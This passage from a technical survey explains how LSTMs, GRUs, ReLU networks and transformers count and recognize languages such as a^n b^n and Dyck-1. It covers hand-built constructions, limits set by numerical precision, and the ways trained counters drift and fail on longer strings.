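The LSTM's memory cell follows the rule c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t. This is the same linear update, with the forget gate f_t as the recurrent weight and i_t g_t as the step. The cell counts exactly if f_t is always 1 and i_t g_t is 1 for one symbol and −1 for the other.

The network computes these values from the current symbol and its own previous output:

- f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)
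- i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)
- g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t−1} + b_g)

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When its input is large, σ is so close to 1 that the gate acts as a constant, which is called saturation. In exact arithmetic σ never reaches 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic it rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17, and tanh does so at about 9.

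Saturated gates give the cell four operations:

| Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New value of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | c_{t−1} + 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | c_{t−1} − 1 |
| 1 | 0 | any | c_{t−1} |
| 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

These are the operations of the simplified counter machine that Weiss and colleagues defined. They argue that training can reach and maintain such a solution relatively easily, because the weights only have to be large, and a weight of 40 works as well as a weight of 50.

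The rest of the network receives the cell's value c_t as h_t = o_t tanh(c_t), where o_t is the output gate. Testing for zero is easy because tanh(0) is 0 and tanh of any other whole number has absolute value at least 0.76. But tanh(10) and tanh(11) both round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the network cannot compare two large counters from h_t. For a^n b^n c^n, it therefore has to use counters that return to zero. "Peephole" connections, which feed the cell's value directly into the gates, remove this restriction.

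Exact counting also depends on having separate input and forget gates. Some LSTM variants save parameters by setting the input gate to 1 − f_t, where f_t is the forget gate. A cell that keeps all its old value then adds nothing, so it cannot count without limit, as Weiss and colleagues note.

### An LSTM built by hand

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, followed this recipe to build an LSTM that predicts a^n b^n perfectly, so that they could compare trained networks with a known correct solution. The network reads a marker, #, at the start of each string and predicts the same marker at the end. The strings come from a random process that adds another a and b with probability 0.7 and stops with probability 0.3, so each possible next symbol has a well-defined correct probability at every step.

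The network has three memory cells. Every weight is zero except those in the output layer and the following:

| Part | Weights | Values it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 127 from # to cells 1 and 2; 127 from a and −127 from b to cell 3 | (1, 1, 0) on #, (0, 0, 1) on a, (0, 0, −1) on b |
| Input and forget gates | Bias of 127 | Always 1 |
| Output gate | 254 from one symbol to each cell, bias of −127 | 1 for the current symbol's cell, 0 for the others |

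The first two cells are set to 1 by the opening marker and stay there. The third holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. The output gate lets through only the first cell on #, only the second on a, and only the third on b. On aabb the network runs as follows:

| Symbol read | Memory | Output h | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| # | 1, 1, 0 | 0.76, 0, 0 | a 70%, end 30% |
| a | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0.76, 0 | a 70%, b 30% |
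| a | 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0.76, 0 | a 70%, b 30% |
| b | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.76 | b |
| b | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | end |

The final layer turns three output values into four different predictions. Its bias encodes the prediction "end", which the layer makes when all three values are zero. Each output value has weights that cancel this bias and replace it with another prediction. Lan and colleagues chose these weights by taking logarithms of the target probabilities, since the final softmax function turns logarithms back into probabilities. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so they added 1/16,383 to every target.

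The third output value is 0.76 when one b remains, 0.96 when two remain, and close to 1 for larger counts. This variation doesn't cause errors, because a larger value only raises the probability the network assigns to b as the next symbol.

Unlike the textbook machine for a^n b^n, this network has no rejecting state. Its output depends only on the current symbol and the count, so after the illegal string aaba it makes the same predictions as after aa. The error still shows up in the probability of the full string, which is near zero because the network gave almost no probability to another a after the first b.

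The network made no errors for any n from 1 to 1,500. Lan and colleagues state that it can be shown to be correct for any n, which holds for ideal arithmetic.

### Counting with ReLU

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Replacing tanh with ReLU in an Elman network gives h_t = max(0, W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b), which has no upper limit. With U = 1 and a step of 1, the unit can count by keeping its previous value and adding 1 for each symbol it counts.

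One such unit can also count down, but not below zero. On `())(` its values are 1, 0, 0, 1. The second closing bracket doesn't change the value, so the string appears to have one bracket open even though it contains two of each. Weiss and colleagues therefore use two units for each counter. One increases by 1 at each opening bracket, the other at each closing bracket, and a small classifier checks whether the two are equal.

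ReLU networks are hard to train because their unbounded activations, which let them count, also let errors grow. If the recurrent weight is 1.01 instead of 1, the network multiplies a value by about 145 over 500 steps. Gradients pass back through the same weights, so they can explode too.

### Why tanh networks and GRUs run out of room

A tanh unit can approximate a counter if its steps are small. Suppose it computes h_t = tanh(h_{t−1} + 0.01) on each a and h_t = tanh(h_{t−1} − 0.01) on each b. Near zero, tanh hardly changes its input, so after up to about a dozen a's, an equal number of b's brings the value back to within half a step of zero. But tanh shrinks larger values more, so the unit levels off at about 0.3. From there it takes about 26 b's to return to zero, whether the string had 100 a's or 10,000.

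A smaller step lets the network count further, but there is still a limit. Weiss and colleagues conclude that training can find a step that suits the counts in the training data, but that larger counts soon exceed the range the network can handle.

A GRU has the same problem for a different reason. Each update averages the old state with a bounded candidate u_t, using the gate z_t as the weight on the old state. If z_t saturates, the unit either keeps its old value or replaces it entirely. To count, the unit has to hold z_t at a precise value in between, and a small error in that value affects every step.

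Weiss and colleagues describe one way a GRU could count. With z_t = 1/2 and u_t = 0, each symbol halves the stored value, so the value records how many symbols have arrived. The GRU cannot reverse this by doubling the value, because z_t would have to be 2 and the gate cannot exceed 1. To check that the b's match the a's, it would need a second unit to count the b's and a way to compare two very small numbers. Starting from 1, a 32-bit floating-point number reaches zero after 150 halvings.

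Several bounded units might instead count in binary, with a positive value meaning 1 and a negative value meaning 0. Weiss and colleagues prove that a single-layer tanh network cannot do this with three or more bits if one symbol raises the count and another lowers it. Each unit's input is the sum of one term from the previous state and one from the current symbol, so switching from the "down" symbol to the "up" symbol changes the input to the middle bit's unit by the same amount, d, in every state.

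"Up" must change a count of 1 (binary 001) to 010, and "down" must change it to 000. The middle bit is 1 only after "up", so d must be positive. "Up" must change a count of 3 (011) to 100, and "down" must change it to 010. Here the middle bit is 1 only after "down", so d must be negative. No value of d satisfies both conditions, and the same argument holds if the network has more units.

### Counting around fixed points

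Researchers in the 1990s found that small networks with bounded units had learned to count over a limited range by a mechanism unlike a counter. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained networks with two sigmoid (logistic) hidden units on a^n b^n up to n = 11. The best network was correct up to n = 18. Both of its hidden units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find one whose value rose with each a.

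The network counts using fixed points, which are states that an update leaves unchanged. As it reads a's, its state approaches an attracting fixed point, and the remaining distance encodes the count. The first b moves the state close to a different, repelling fixed point. Each later b moves it farther away, until the last b takes it across the boundary where the network's prediction changes from b to a, the start of the next string. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

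The network counts correctly only if the expansion undoes the contraction. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, reports a network in which each *a* multiplies the distance from the attracting point by about −0.775 and each *b* multiplies the distance from the repelling point by about −1.36. The minus signs mean that the state jumps from one side of the point to the other. The product of the two factors is 1.05, close to the ideal value of 1.

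*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995) compares these factors in four networks:

| Factor per a | Factor per b | Factor per b for an exact match | Largest n correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.242 | 1.29 | 4.14 | 7 |
| 0.408 | 0.832 | 2.45 | 8 |
| −0.710 | −1.455 | −1.409 | 16 |
| −0.637 | −1.536 | −1.57 | 25 |

The two networks with closely matched factors counted much further, though four networks are too few to establish a rule. The network must also carry the distance over from one fixed point to the other when the input changes from a to b. This happens if the attracting point for a lies on the line along which b first moves states towards the repelling point for b.

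The same mechanism can handle a count that changes direction more than once. The network that reached n = 16 also predicted the end of aabaabbb correctly, although it was trained only on strings of the form a^n b^n.

Numerical precision limits the range. With a factor of −0.71, the distance to the attracting point after 50 a's is about 4 hundred-millionths of its starting value. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 hundred-millionths apart, so the network can no longer distinguish 50 a's from 51. A factor closer to −1 shrinks the distance more slowly, and Wiles and Elman extended the range to n = 85 by adjusting the recurrent weights by hand. But if the factor goes below −1, the point repels instead of attracting. Wiles and colleagues report that gradient-based training became unstable near this border and repeatedly lost the solution.

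### LSTMs among the counter machines

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, turned the contrast between these networks into a general classification. He considered what happens as all of a network's weights are multiplied by an ever larger number. In the limit every gate is 0 or 1 and every tanh is −1 or 1, which makes it possible to count the states that the network can reach:

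- A tanh unit has two possible values, so k units have at most 2^k states.
- A GRU unit starts at 0 and can then only keep its value or replace it with −1 or 1, so k units have at most 3^k states.
- An LSTM cell can go one higher or one lower at each step, so after n symbols it has at most 2n + 1 possible values, and k cells have at most (2n + 1)^k states.

Saturated tanh networks and GRUs are therefore finite automata, and Merrill proves that they can recognize every regular language. A saturated LSTM has memory that grows polynomially with the length of the string, like a counter machine's, so it cannot recognize marked palindromes, however many cells it has.

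It is less certain exactly where LSTMs fall among the counter machines. They can do everything the simplified machine of Weiss and colleagues can do, and apparently more. In that machine, the symbol alone determines how a counter changes. In a^n b a^n, however, the letter a has to raise the counter before the b and lower it afterwards. An LSTM can do this because its gates also depend on its previous output, and Weiss and colleagues observed this in a network trained on the language.

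In later work on counter automata, Merrill suggests that much of a saturated LSTM's capacity lies within the counter languages, but he does not prove that all of it does. A saturated LSTM can test whether a counter is above some threshold, such as 5, while a counter machine can only test for zero. Merrill proved that threshold tests add no power, because a counter machine can test against a threshold m by counting in blocks of m and using its finite states to record the remainder and the sign. The proof covers only tests on one counter at a time, and an LSTM can also apply a threshold to a weighted sum of several cells.

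Real networks can succeed at counting tasks that the saturated analysis implies they should fail. In 2019, Merrill trained tanh networks, GRUs and LSTMs with two hidden units on strings of the form a^n b^n c, with n up to 1,000, and tested them with n from 2,000 to 2,200. All three predicted the final c every time and were right on at least 99.9% of all symbols, although the tanh network and the GRU should have failed under the saturated analysis.

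He then added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to the stored values. The LSTM stayed at 99.9%, but the tanh network fell to 49.9% and the GRU to 53.9%. The tanh network and the GRU still predicted every final c. A network that predicted c throughout the b's would do the same and score about 50%. The noise removed the fine distinctions that bounded units rely on, while an LSTM's counts are a whole unit apart.

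However, the scores do not show that the networks count exactly. A test string has over 4,000 symbols, so a network can make several wrong predictions and still score 99.9%, and only the error at the first b is unavoidable. A network that began predicting c a few symbols early could get the same score.

### The limit set by number formats

Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, prove that a ReLU network of finite precision recognizes only regular languages, while Weiss and colleagues say that such a network can count without limit. The results differ because Korsky and Berwick fix the total number of bits in each unit, which makes any network a finite automaton, whereas Weiss and colleagues rule out ever finer fractions but let the stored values grow. Merrill makes this explicit by allowing a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the string's length,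 which is the number needed to write down the count.

Real computers store each floating-point number in a fixed number of bits, which limits how high a network can count exactly. These bits hold a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format often used to train large networks, has a wider range than the standard 16-bit format but fewer significant digits.

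| Format | Significant binary digits | Counting by ones is exact up to |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 24 | 16,777,216 |
| 16-bit | 11 | 2,048 |
| Bfloat16 | 8 | 256 |

Above 16,777,216, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result halfway between two representable numbers, which the standard rule rounds back to 16,777,216. The counter therefore stops increasing, though it can still count down correctly. If the hand-built LSTM kept its memory in bfloat16, its counter would stop at 256, so it would predict the end of the string after 256 b's for every larger n.

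Exact counting also depends on the step size. A counter that moves by 0.5 can take as many exact steps as one that moves by 1, because halving a number changes only its exponent. A step of 0.1 has no exact binary form, so the additions involve rounding, and equal numbers of steps up and down may not cancel. The condition b = −a is therefore enough for exact counting in ideal arithmetic but not always on a computer.

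The limit also affects the two exact designs differently. An LSTM cell that counts up and down stores only the current depth, so it never exceeds 1 on a string of a million `()` pairs. The paired ReLU units store the total numbers of opening and closing brackets, so on the same string each would reach a million, far more than either 16-bit format can count exactly.

The precision limit of 32-bit arithmetic is far beyond the lengths in these experiments, so it cannot explain why trained LSTMs miscount after a few hundred symbols. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM that failed on a^n b^n beyond n = 256, which matches the bfloat16 limit only by coincidence. They attribute its errors to gates that had not fully saturated, which made the counter's steps up and down slightly unequal.

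## How and when do trained recurrent counters fail?

Most trained recurrent networks count correctly somewhat beyond their training range and then begin to miscount. An LSTM usually miscounts because its steps up and down differ slightly in size or because its memory loses a little of its value at each symbol. Both faults are too small to matter on short strings. How far the network counts correctly depends on the size of the fault and, if the memory loses value, on how deeply the test strings nest.

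### Early LSTMs on a^n b^n c^n

Gers and Schmidhuber reported in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (2001) that LSTMs were, as far as they knew, the first recurrent networks to learn a context-sensitive language, a^n b^n c^n. Bodén and Wiles had trained another kind of recurrent network on the same language with n up to 10, but the best of those networks generalized only up to n = 12.

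In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured how far LSTMs with two memory cells generalize to longer strings. The network read correct strings and had to predict exactly which symbols could come next, including the end of the string. Ten networks trained by gradient descent on n up to 10 were correct up to n = 28 on average, and the best was correct up to n = 52. Training on n up to 40 was enough for correct predictions at every n up to 500, the largest value tested.

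They then replaced gradient descent with a Kalman filter, which uses all earlier training steps to decide how to change each weight. With training strings still limited to n = 10, the average range rose to 434 and the best network reached 2,743. Under another setting, one network was correct up to n = 10,000. The architecture had not changed, so the short range of the first networks was due to the weights gradient descent had found.

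A modern re-implementation, cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, gives similar figures for ordinary training. It trained five small LSTMs on n up to 10. On a^n b^n c^n, their median range was 24 and the best was 29. On the easier a^n b^n, three of the five reached the test's upper limit of 100.

In the networks that Gers and colleagues examined, one cell typically compared the a's with the b's and the other compared the b's with the c's. The step up was slightly smaller than the step down, so the last b takes the counter just below zero rather than exactly to zero. This helps a network that predicts a change of letter when its counter falls to zero or below.

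The difference between the two step sizes also limits how high the network can count. Suppose the counter rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 1 for each b. With one b left, the counter is at 1 − 0.01n and should still be above zero. At n = 100 it is zero, so the network predicts the change one symbol too early. In general, a counter with steady steps and a fixed threshold can be right for every n up to N only if its two steps differ by less than about one part in N. For the network that reached 10,000, that means a difference of no more than about 0.01%.

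### Unequal steps

Weiss and colleagues trained their networks to accept or reject strings, so their results also show which incorrect strings a drifting counter accepts. Their ten-unit LSTM, trained on strings up to n = 100, rejected a^n b^n beyond n = 256 and, for a range of larger n, accepted a^n b^(n+1) instead.

They illustrate the fault with a counter that goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98. If the network accepts whenever the counter ends less than 0.5 from zero, the results are as follows:

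| String | Final value of the counter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a^49 b^49 | 0.49 | Accept |
| a^50 b^50 | 0.50 | Reject |
| a^100 b^100 | 1.00 | Reject |
| a^100 b^101 | 0.02 | Accept |
| a^200 b^202 | 0.04 | Accept |

Each matched pair adds 0.01 to the error. By n = 100 the error is about one step, and one extra b cancels it. This counter accepts a^n b^(n+1) from n = 49 to n = 147, and then a^n b^(n+2) from n = 147 to n = 245. It still counts, but it gives a and b slightly different weights when it compares their totals. If the trained LSTM had a similar acceptance range, its failure just after n = 256 implies that its steps differed by about 0.2%.

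The LSTM trained on a^n b^n c^n with n up to 50 failed in a similar order. After n = 100 it began to accept a^n b^(n+1) c^n as well as the correct string, and after n = 120 it accepted only the incorrect one. The range of n where it accepted both strings suggests that its acceptance range was slightly wider than one counting step.

The GRU failed differently. It wrongly accepted a^n b^(n+1) for n above 38 and a^n b^(n+2) for n above 97, but still accepted the correct string, a^n b^n, up to n = 198. It could no longer tell neighbouring counts apart, as would be expected if its stored values get closer together as the count grows. If it had been tested only on correct strings, its range would have been measured as 198, fairly close to the LSTM's 256.

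The GRU's training data contained few strings that would have exposed this. Weiss and colleagues chose the numbers of a's and b's independently for their negative examples, so only about one in a hundred had exactly one b too many. On a separate test where each count was within two of a shared value between 0 and 200, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%.

### Counts that change direction

A counter for Dyck-1 has to reverse direction many times. Suzgun and colleagues tested this with networks of three to eight hidden units, trained on strings of up to 50 symbols. A string counted as correct only if the network listed the permitted next symbols correctly at every position. The table gives median percentages over ten runs:

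| Language | LSTM, 2–50 symbols | LSTM, 52–100 | GRU, 52–100 | Elman network, 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 100 | 100 | 84.4 | 7.2 |
| Shuffle-Dyck, two types | 100 | 99.4 | 93.1 | 2.8 |
| Shuffle-Dyck, six types | 100 | 98.1 | 85.1 | 0.2 |
| Dyck-2 | 31.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

On Dyck-1, nine of the ten LSTMs made no errors on the longer strings and the tenth got one string wrong. A single hidden unit was enough to learn the language. In an LSTM trained on six bracket types, six of the eight memory cells closely followed the depths of the six types.

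The LSTMs were less reliable with six types than with one, and the worst run got only 82.9% of the longer strings right. A string with six types requires six counters, and a mistake in any of them makes the whole string wrong. On Dyck-2, even the best LSTM got fewer than half of the strings in the training range right. Its memory cells appeared to count in some complicated way.

Suzgun and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can perform unbounded dynamic counting, but their longest test strings had 100 symbols, and a Dyck-1 string of that length can nest at most 50 brackets deep.

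### Strings of 1,000 symbols

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the Dyck-1 experiment and added 100 test strings of 1,000 symbols. They trained ten LSTMs, ten GRUs and thirty ReLU networks, each with one recurrent unit, and kept the ten best of the ReLU networks because many of the others did not learn the task at all.

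| Network | Strings of 52–100 symbols correct, mean (range) | Mean first point of failure on 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% (99.8–100) | 917 |
| ReLU | 74.2% (33.5–100) | 872 |
| GRU | 92.5% (90.7–95.6) | 473 |

No LSTM or GRU got any 1,000-symbol string entirely right. One ReLU network got 4% of these strings right, although the ReLU networks did worst on strings of 52 to 100 symbols.

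A mean first failure at position 917 overstates how accurately the LSTMs counted. In this task the right answer depends only on whether any bracket is open, so an error in the counter doesn't affect the output until the count is close to zero. If all balanced strings of 1,000 symbols are equally likely, the count returns to zero about three times on average, including at the last symbol. A counter can therefore be off by several units for hundreds of symbols before its output is wrong. The late failures are consistent with counters that had drifted long before and gave a wrong answer when the last open bracket closed.

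For LSTMs, the loss on short validation strings accounted for about half of the variation in the first point of failure across 60 networks saved at different stages of training. For ReLU networks it accounted for only 9%, so a ReLU network with a low loss could still fail early.

### A leaking memory

Drift can come from unequal steps or from a forget gate slightly below 1, which removes a small fraction of the stored value at every symbol. Suppose the steps are exactly +1 and −1 and the forget gate is always f. After n opening brackets, the counter holds (1 − f^n)/(1 − f), a little less than n. After the n matching closing brackets, it holds −(1 − f^n)²/(1 − f) instead of zero.

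With f = 0.9999 and n = 500, the counter peaks at about 488 and ends at about −24. On 500 separate pairs, `()()()...`, a string with the same length and the same number of each bracket, it ends at about −0.05.

The difference arises because the leak takes a fraction of whatever the counter holds, so it removes more when many brackets are open. The total error is roughly 1 − f multiplied by the sum of the depths at every position in the string:

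| String of 1,000 symbols | Sum of depths | Final value of the counter |
|---|---|---|
| 500 separate pairs | 500 | −0.05 |
| 50 blocks, each 10 deep | 5,000 | −0.48 |
| Random balanced string, on average | about 18,900 | −1.8 |
| 10 blocks, each 50 deep | 25,000 | −2.4 |
| One block, 500 deep | 250,000 | −24 |

By contrast, if the step up were 0.002 larger than the step down and nothing leaked, the error would be 1 on every string in the table. Depth can therefore matter more than length, but only when the memory leaks. This leaking counter would never fall much below −0.5, even on an endless series of separate pairs, because the leak also shrinks the error that has already built up.

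The error from a leak grows with the square of the depth. With a forget gate value of f = 0.9999 and an acceptance range of 0.5 on either side of zero, the network accepts a single block up to a depth of 70. Accepting a depth of 500 would require f to be within about 0.000002 of 1, which means raising the input to the gate's sigmoid from about 9.2 to about 13.1.

On the deepest possible string of 100 symbols, the leaking counter ends at −0.25, well inside the acceptance range. It would therefore get every string in the test by Suzgun and colleagues right but still fail on typical strings of 1,000 symbols, so the results at the two lengths are consistent.

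Two faults in a network can also cancel over part of its range. If the step up is 1.005 instead of 1, the counter with f = 0.9999 ends almost exactly at zero for a block 50 deep. It ends at −0.5 for a block 100 deep and at −3 for one 200 deep. The errors cannot cancel at every depth, because the error from the step size grows in proportion to the depth and the error from f grows with its square.

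### The zigzag test

El-Naggar and colleagues designed a test that separates errors due to depth from errors due to length. Each string has 2,000 symbols and repeats a block of j opening brackets followed by j closing ones, so its maximum depth is j. They used ten values of j from 10 to 1,000.

The LSTMs and GRUs did better when j was small, which is evidence that their error depended on the stored value, as it does with a leak. Unequal steps alone would not produce this result, because they add the same error for each pair at any depth. If anything, the error should then appear sooner in small blocks, because the count returns to zero more often.

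With j = 500, the count should first return to zero at position 1,000. The three kinds of network mostly failed at different places:

- The LSTMs failed shortly before position 1,000. Their counters reached zero while some brackets were still open. The leaking counter with f = 0.9999 does this too, at about position 976.
- The ReLU networks failed most often at position 1,000 itself, which means that the counter had not come all the way down. Others failed earlier, because their steps down were too large.
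- The GRUs failed soon after position 500, when the closing brackets began. Their steps down were relatively large when the stored value was high, so a few closing brackets undid many opening ones.

A quick inspection of the LSTMs found saturated gates in only a few networks. A ReLU unit has no gates, so it can count without saturation. El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that this is why the only network to get any of the 1,000-symbol strings right was a ReLU network. Training can occasionally reach nearly exact weights, though most attempts do poorly.

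The direction of the error also matters in a ReLU network, because a unit's value cannot go below zero. A unit that adds 0.99 for each `(` and subtracts 1 for each `)` returns to exactly zero after every `()` pair, so its error doesn't accumulate. A unit that adds 1 and subtracts 0.99 gains 0.01 with each pair and reaches 5 after 500 pairs. The first unit can still fail on a deeply nested block, where it reaches zero before all the brackets have closed.

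### Trained weights and the exact conditions

The linear network with one unit counts exactly if its recurrent weight is 1 and its steps are equal and opposite. In their 2023 study, El-Naggar and colleagues trained such networks on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets and compared the learned weights with these conditions. Longer training strings brought the weights closer to the conditions, but the weights generally did not meet them exactly.

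One version of the task asked only whether a string had more opening than closing brackets. The other had three answers: more, equal or fewer. The table shows mean accuracy over ten runs for networks without a bias term:

| Length of training strings | Two answers: 20 symbols, 50 symbols | Three answers: 20 symbols, 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.2%, 69.0% | 55.6%, 51.4% |
| 4 | 94.8%, 89.3% | 79.5%, 67.2% |
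| 8 | 96.9%, 92.7% | 94.4%, 85.7% |

In the two-answer task, every network reached 100% accuracy on its training strings, so training accuracy could not be used to detect the remaining error. The steps for opening brackets were also smaller on average than those for closing brackets, the same imbalance that Gers and colleagues found in LSTMs. The task may encourage this imbalance because a balanced string belongs with the "not more" answers, so a counter that ends slightly below zero still gives the correct answer. With three answers, the network must distinguish balanced strings from those with counts above and below zero, and the average imbalance did not appear.

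### Near misses

Tests of whether a network rejects incorrect strings can also make a poor counter look good. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained LSTMs to accept or reject strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They used three kinds of negative example: random strings, correct strings with up to a quarter of their symbols edited, and near misses such as a^(n−1) b^(n+1) c^n.

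They compared these LSTMs with two other networks. One was an LSTM whose recurrent weights stayed at their random starting values, so that training changed only the final classifier. The other was a second-order recurrent network, which multiplies entries of the input by entries of the previous state and, according to Dave and colleagues, has no mechanism for counting. These are the mean accuracies over ten runs on a^n b^n c^n:

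| Negative examples | Trained LSTM | LSTM with random recurrent weights | Second-order network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 99.3% | 93.1% | 99.3% |
| Edited strings | 90.2% | 78.6% | 97.3% |
| Near misses | 74.4% | 74.5% | 82.1% |

With random negative examples, even the network with an untrained recurrent part scored 93%. With near misses as negatives, training the recurrent part did not improve scores on average, though the runs varied widely and the best trained LSTM reached 87.5%. The kind of negative example changed in both training and testing, so part of the drop may come from a harder learning problem.

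The bracket results support the same conclusion. With edited negatives, LSTMs averaged 87.4% on Dyck-2 and 82.9% on Dyck-1, although Dyck-2 needs a stack and Dyck-1 only a counter. The Dyck-2 networks had four hidden units instead of two, but a score that is higher for the harder language is a poor measure of what a network's memory can do.

Dave and colleagues trace the LSTM's failures to a mismatch between its memory cell and its classifier, which receives the cell's value only through tanh and so cannot tell large counts apart. In their plots for Dyck-1, the cell's value changed steadily during a run of opening brackets but stopped tracking the count when a closing bracket appeared.

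This limit can explain only part of the failure, because the classifier can still easily read a counter that returns exactly to zero. The limit matters once the counter has drifted. If a balanced string leaves the counter at −24, the classifier receives almost exactly −1, as it would for −23 or −25, so it cannot correct the error.

Some counting tasks, such as Majority, are also insensitive to drift. In a random string of 500 bits, the numbers of 1s and 0s differ by about 18 on average, so an error of one or two counts rarely changes the answer. The best LSTM in the study by Butoi and colleagues scored 100% on Majority.

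### Two LSTMs that kept counting

Trained counters can avoid drift. In *Counting in Language with RNNs*, Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini (2018) trained 20 small LSTMs with peephole connections from the cell to the gates on a^n b^n with n up to 10. Two of them were still correct beyond n = 100,000, when testing stopped. The other 18 reached n = 18 on average and 433 at best. LSTMs without peepholes reached 19 on average and 32 at best.

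To count that far, the two successful networks must have matched their steps to within about one part in 100,000. They must also have had almost no leak. Even a forget gate at the largest 32-bit number below 1, which is about 0.00000006 less than 1, would produce an error of nearly 600 counts at n = 100,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gate must therefore have been exactly 1 for most of the string.

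The peepholes may have contributed to this. The count's contribution to the gates' inputs grows with the count, and can saturate a gate once it is large enough. A plot of one of the two networks on a short string shows the cell moving by a constant step of about 0.4 for each a and reversing those steps for the b's. In the best GRU, the steps shrank as the a's accumulated.

Fun and colleagues suspected that the GRU's shared gate caused the failure, so they built a version with separate gates for keeping old values and adding new ones. It did no better than the ordinary GRU with two units. Separate gates make steady counting possible, but they were not enough for the network to learn it.

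Peepholes did not improve typical generalization either. After training on a^n b^n c^n with n up to 40, the largest LSTMs generalized to n = 54 on average with peepholes and n = 56 without them. The best run with peepholes reached n = 936, compared with n = 90 for the best run without them.

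## How do transformers count and match brackets, and why do they fail on longer strings?

A transformer counts brackets by averaging over the symbols read so far, since it has no running count to update. The average gives the number of open brackets as a fraction of the string's length. In exact arithmetic, this works at any length. Trained networks often fail on longer strings because an extra bracket changes the average less as the string grows, and because most positional encodings take unfamiliar values beyond the training lengths.

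### Counting by averaging

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a transformer can recognize Dyck-1 by giving each opening bracket the value 1 and each closing bracket the value −1. Attention puts equal weight on every symbol so far, so after i symbols its output is the number of open brackets divided by i. The unbalanced string `())(` gives these values:

| Symbol read | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
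| Opening minus closing brackets | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |

The final average is zero, as it would be for a balanced string, so the network must also check the earlier positions. It stores the average and its negative in two entries and applies ReLU to both. The second entry is then positive only where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, as they do after the third symbol. A later attention layer averages this entry over the whole string, and the result is zero only if no prefix had a negative average. Shuffle-Dyck needs one such pair of entries for each bracket type.

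A surplus of one bracket changes the average by 1/n, which is 0.02 in a string of 50 symbols and 0.001 in a string of 1,000. The prefix check can produce a much weaker signal. If the count falls to −1 only at position 500 of a 1,000-symbol string, the second entry is 0.002 at that position, and averaging over the whole string reduces it to 0.000002.

If a trained network treats any average below 0.01 as zero, it can detect one unclosed bracket among 50 symbols but not among more than 100. At 1,000 symbols, it misses as many as nine.

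Layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size, can help. It turns both (0.02, −0.02) and (0.001, −0.001) into roughly (1, −1). But common implementations add a constant such as 0.00001 to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, normalizing each pair on its own would give about (0.99, −0.99) for a string of 50 symbols but only (0.30, −0.30) for one of 1,000.

### Matching bracket types

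A network that only keeps separate averages for round and square brackets cannot reject `([)]`, because it has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) prove in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that two layers are enough if nesting depth has a fixed limit D.

The first layer computes the depth at each position by averaging, which gives the depth divided by the position. These averages are hard to compare directly, since a depth of 2 gives 0.2 at position 10 but 0.02 at position 100. Layer normalization removes the division by position and maps each depth to a point on a quarter-circle, so positions at the same depth get the same point wherever they are in the string.

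In the second layer, each position attends to the most recent opening bracket at its own depth. Take the string `()[()`:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | [ | ( | ) |
| Depth afterwards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

After the fifth symbol the depth is 1. The opening brackets at depth 1 are at positions 1 and 3, and the later one is square. If the next symbol is a closing bracket, it must therefore be square.

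The attention score for an earlier position j is 20D² times the similarity of the two positions' depths, plus 2 if the symbol at j is an opening bracket, plus j/n. The j/n term decides between opening brackets at the same depth. In a string of 1,000 symbols, the scores of two candidates that are two positions apart differ by only 0.002, so softmax would weight them almost equally. The proof avoids this by assuming that the second layer attends only to the highest-scoring position. A trained network would have to magnify the difference, and magnify it more on longer strings.

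Raising the depth limit also puts more points on the same quarter-circle, so neighbouring depths become harder to tell apart. Yao and colleagues use this to explain Ebrahimi and colleagues' finding that trained transformers attended to the last open bracket less consistently in deeper strings.

Their other construction uses D + 1 layers. Each of the first D layers matches the innermost brackets that are still unmatched, and the last layer checks for errors and any brackets left unmatched. For `([])`, the first layer matches the square brackets and the second matches the round ones.

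### Counter languages

Bhattamishra and colleagues found the averaging mechanism in networks they had trained. A one-layer network with one attention head was enough for Shuffle-Dyck. Its attention weights were almost uniform, opening and closing brackets had roughly opposite values, and the attention output correlated at about 0.99 with depth divided by length.

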